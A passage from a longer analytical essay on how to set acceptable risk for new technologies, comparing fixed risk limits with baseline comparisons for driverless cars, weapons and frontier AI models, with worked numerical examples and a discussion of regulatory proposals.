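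People also disagree about which human driver to use as the comparison. The average includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at their phones. Drunk drivers are involved in about 30% of American road deaths. If they cause that 30% while driving 2% of the miles, the death rate for everyone else is 0.70 ÷ 0.98, or about 71% of the average. A car 20% safer than the average driver would then be about 12% more dangerous than a sober one (0.80 ÷ 0.714). The average is the right baseline for estimating how many lives the car saves if it replaces drivers of every kind, but a sober person deciding whether to drive or take a driverless taxi needs a comparison with sober drivers.

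The comparison also depends on which car the human drives. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) defines positive risk balance by comparison with a state-of-the-art vehicle driven by a person. That baseline includes automatic emergency braking, which many cars on the road lack. This is like comparing an autonomous weapon with a soldier who has the same sensors. Some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, which is safer than either kind of car.

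*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) examines the United Nations rules on automated lane-keeping and the EU's 2022 rules on fully automated vehicles. Both require the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline, but the review finds their criteria for accepting a risk rather loosely defined. The EU rules do suggest a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. Their drafters took this figure from accident data on existing vehicles, so, like the railway limits, it is a fixed limit based on a comparison.

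### Fixed limits for AI

Although AI has no accident record like that of railways or cars, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies and regulators should say how much risk is too much. A risk threshold specifies a probability and a severity of harm. For example, American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which describe what a model can do.

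The main argument for risk thresholds is that they concern the harm itself, which matters because a dangerous-sounding ability may do little harm if few criminals can use it. They also let a company compare the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units and spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. And a company that sets its threshold in advance can't wait to see the risk estimate before deciding how much risk is acceptable.

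A company subject to a fixed limit can still adjust its risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues warn that thresholds encourage companies to produce artificially low figures, which is easy when there is little data on past incidents and much depends on expert judgement. There is also no agreed number to copy from other industries. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. The total risk allowed also depends on whether a limit applies to each hazard or to all of them together. American space regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three launch hazards: debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. If a company could divide its risks into thirty categories and apply the old limit to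 each, the total could be 900 in a million.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and letting them inform decisions but not determine them. This is sensible while risk estimates are so poor, but a company could still release a model that exceeds the limit. Where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cybercrime, they would usually apply the threshold to marginal risk, the risk that AI adds. Like the German transport rule, this sets a fixed limit on the increase in risk, so it still needs a baseline.

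Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in July, try to turn the companies' varied thresholds into common minimum standards. They estimate the harm that AI adds by much the same method as Murray and colleagues, and then adjust the result for how the company releases the model:

added harm under a release plan = exposure factor × added harm if the public can use the model online

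The factor is 1 for public online access, lower if only trusted customers can use the model, and possibly higher if anyone can download it, because users can then remove its safeguards. Suppose a model would add $400 million of harm a year through public access. With hypothetical factors of 0.2 for trusted customers and 3 for downloads, the same model would add $80 million a year if released only to trusted customers and $1.2 billion if released for download. A limit of $1 billion a year would allow the first release but not the second.

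For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues think a common standard is workable, but they describe their numbers as illustrative. They use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. California's AI law treats $1 billion in damage from a single incident as catastrophic, but an extra $1 billion is only 0.2% of that baseline. Nobody could detect that increase in the yearly totals, so an auditor would have to check the company's model of each type of attack. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set any number. For AI that automates AI research, they stopped using expected harm as the measure and propose watching for a jump in the rate of AI progress.

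The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, combines the two approaches differently. Companies that sign it must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and may release a model only if its risk is acceptable. They can do less testing on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant tests of dangerous capabilities, create no materially different ways of causing harm, and have no known feature likely to increase the risk.

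This resembles substantial equivalence, but the code has a better rule about what can serve as a predicate. The reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment itself and been found to have acceptable risks. A model that passed only by comparison therefore can't normally become the reference for the next one, which should prevent a chain like the one behind the ASR XL. However, each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk in the full assessment, so a lenient company could start with a reference model that a stricter one would not have released.

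The code also requires a safety margin, to allow for tests that miss abilities, safeguards that users bypass, and models that improve after testing. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find that developers often leave this margin out. They compare marginal risk with GAMAB, but note that mature industries usually work from a stable baseline, whereas AI companies use many different ones. They also point out that companies judge each type of risk separately. It is unclear how a company should add up the risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and discrimination, or whether one unacceptable risk should stop a release.

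### A two-stage test on three cases

The simplest way to combine the approaches is to apply the fixed limit first and then make the comparison. A new system passes if:

1. total risk with the new system ≤ the limit, and
2. total risk with the new system ≤ total risk without it.

Suppose the limit is 10 deaths a year. In one case, an old system causes 40 deaths and a new one would cause 20. In a second, the old system causes 5 and the new one would cause 8. In a third, the new system causes 20 deaths, but people keep using the old one just as much.

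| Case | Deaths before | Deaths after | Within the limit of 10? | No worse than before? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 40, new 20, old one retired | 40 | 20 | No | Yes |
| Old 5, new 8, old one retired | 5 | 8 | Yes | No |
| Old 40, new 20, both in use | 40 | 60 | No | No |

The test rejects all three. When the old system causes 5 deaths and the new one 8, a fixed limit alone would let a more dangerous system replace a safer one. The replacement might still be right if the new system had large benefits, such as treating many more patients, but its maker would have to argue for them openly.

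When both systems stay in use, the new one looks twice as safe per use but adds 20 deaths. As with the two weapons, total deaths fall only if the new system replaces more than half of the old one's use. Even then, the total cannot fall to 10 or below, because the new system alone causes 20 deaths.

The hard case is when both systems exceed the limit and the new one would fully replace the old. Refusing the new system may then leave the more dangerous one in use.

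### Whether to accept 20 deaths in place of 40

A defender of the comparison will say that refusal leads to 20 more deaths a year, and that the limit protects nobody if the old system can go on breaking it. Real regulators are also less rigid than the test. HSE accepts that emergency workers may briefly take risks in the intolerable region to save lives, and that where a hazard such as asbestos is already widespread, a ban alone does not fully solve the problem. It also accepts that upgrading old plant to modern standards may not be reasonably practicable, so a factory can run for years at a risk that HSE would not allow in a new one.

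A defender of the limit can reply that the old system, at 40, is further above the limit of 10 than the new one, at 20, so the old system should be withdrawn as well. The law of war likewise forbids both the bomb and the drone when the target is too unimportant to justify using either. Approving the new system may also make it permanent. Its maker will have customers and a factory to protect, and there will be less pressure to build something that meets the limit.

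That last argument can be tested with numbers. Suppose that approving the new system means 20 deaths a year for the next ten years, or 200 in all. If regulators refuse it, the old system causes 40 deaths a year for *T* years, until somebody builds one that causes 8. The total over ten years is:

40*T* + 8 × (10 − *T*) = 80 + 32*T*

This is less than 200 only if *T* is below 3.75 years. Refusal therefore saves lives if a much better system is coming soon and approval would keep it off the market for the rest of the decade. If approval would not delay the better system, approval is better however short the wait.

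Whether to accept 20 deaths depends largely on whether anyone can stop the old system. A commander can call off an attack, so the hard case seldom arises in this form in war. But no government is going to stop people driving, and nobody can recall an AI model that thousands of people have downloaded. In those situations the case for accepting 20 deaths is strong, preferably under a licence that expires. A regulator could approve the new system for three years, require the old one to be withdrawn, and renew the licence only if deaths had fallen to 15, and later to 10.

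A temporary licence is harder to defend if the limit is there because the act itself is wrong, and not just because of how much harm it does. Someone who thinks a machine must never select a person to kill won't accept 20 such killings a year because there used to be 40, and wouldn't accept a limit of 10 either.

### Who sets the baseline, and from what date

Norway's petroleum rules have left oil companies to write their own criteria for acceptable risk. *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities* (2012), a journal article, opposes this. According to slides from the country's petroleum regulator, PTIL/PSA, the problem is that "weak criteria" are the right choice from a business perspective. In American aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues note, the regulator sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic accidents. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate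 bodies to set limits for AI. Companies know more about their models, but they can share that knowledge with regulators without deciding how many deaths are acceptable.

Whoever sets the baseline must also choose its date. If the baseline moves with each release, risk can rise gradually, but a baseline that never moves can become too lenient as technology improves. The FDA said in 2018 that nearly a fifth of its clearances relied on predicates (the earlier devices used for comparison) that were more than ten years old. A regulator could avoid both problems by requiring a new system to be no riskier than the fixed baseline or the current one, whichever is lower. If the risk was 10 in 2023 and is 30 now, the limit for the new system would be 10. If the risk has instead fallen to 6, the limit would be 6.

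This rule is strict and would often produce the hard case, since a system that reduced today's 30 to 20 would fail. The EU's railways have a milder rule, aimed at companies that make a large change in small steps. To decide whether a change is significant enough to need a full assessment, a railway must consider it together with all related safety changes since the last full assessment.

### Proof of displacement and harms that cannot be traded

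The makers of a new system should also have to show that it will replace the old one. An army could do so by scrapping its old shells, and a taxi company by selling its old cars. An AI developer can withdraw its own previous model but not a competitor's. If nobody can show that the old system will be withdrawn, it is safest to assume that both will stay in use, as in the case with 60 deaths.

The limit must also apply to total harm rather than harm per use, and regulators have to divide it among everyone who contributes to that total. If ten AI developers are each allowed 10 units of risk, the actual limit is 100 units.

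The hardest choice is which harms can be offset against one another. GAMAB allows a railway to offset deaths among track workers by saving passengers' lives. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar principle under which a risk may be acceptable if a company has reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much. Applied to AI, that could let a developer offset a greater risk of a pandemic by reducing online fraud. Few people would accept this, even if someone could calculate how much less fraud would make up for the added risk.

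Separate limits for each group and each serious kind of harm would prevent this. ALARP's limit of 1 in 10,000 already applies to each person rather than to an average, so a factory can't make up for endangering its nearest neighbours by protecting people farther away. Some rules exclude a harm from the calculation entirely. HSE cites a British ban on employing anyone under 18 in lead smelting, which applies however well a smelter controls its fumes. The German ethics commission that asked for a positive risk balance also forbade programming cars to choose between victims by age, sex or physical condition, although it allowed programming that reduces the overall number of injuries.

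The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would work in the same way. An army could still use the comparison to choose between two weapons aimed at radars or warships, but it could not justify drones that select and shoot people by pointing to the people its bombs would have killed. Each exclusion of this kind also rules out some exchanges that would have saved lives, including the one in Wood's command centre.
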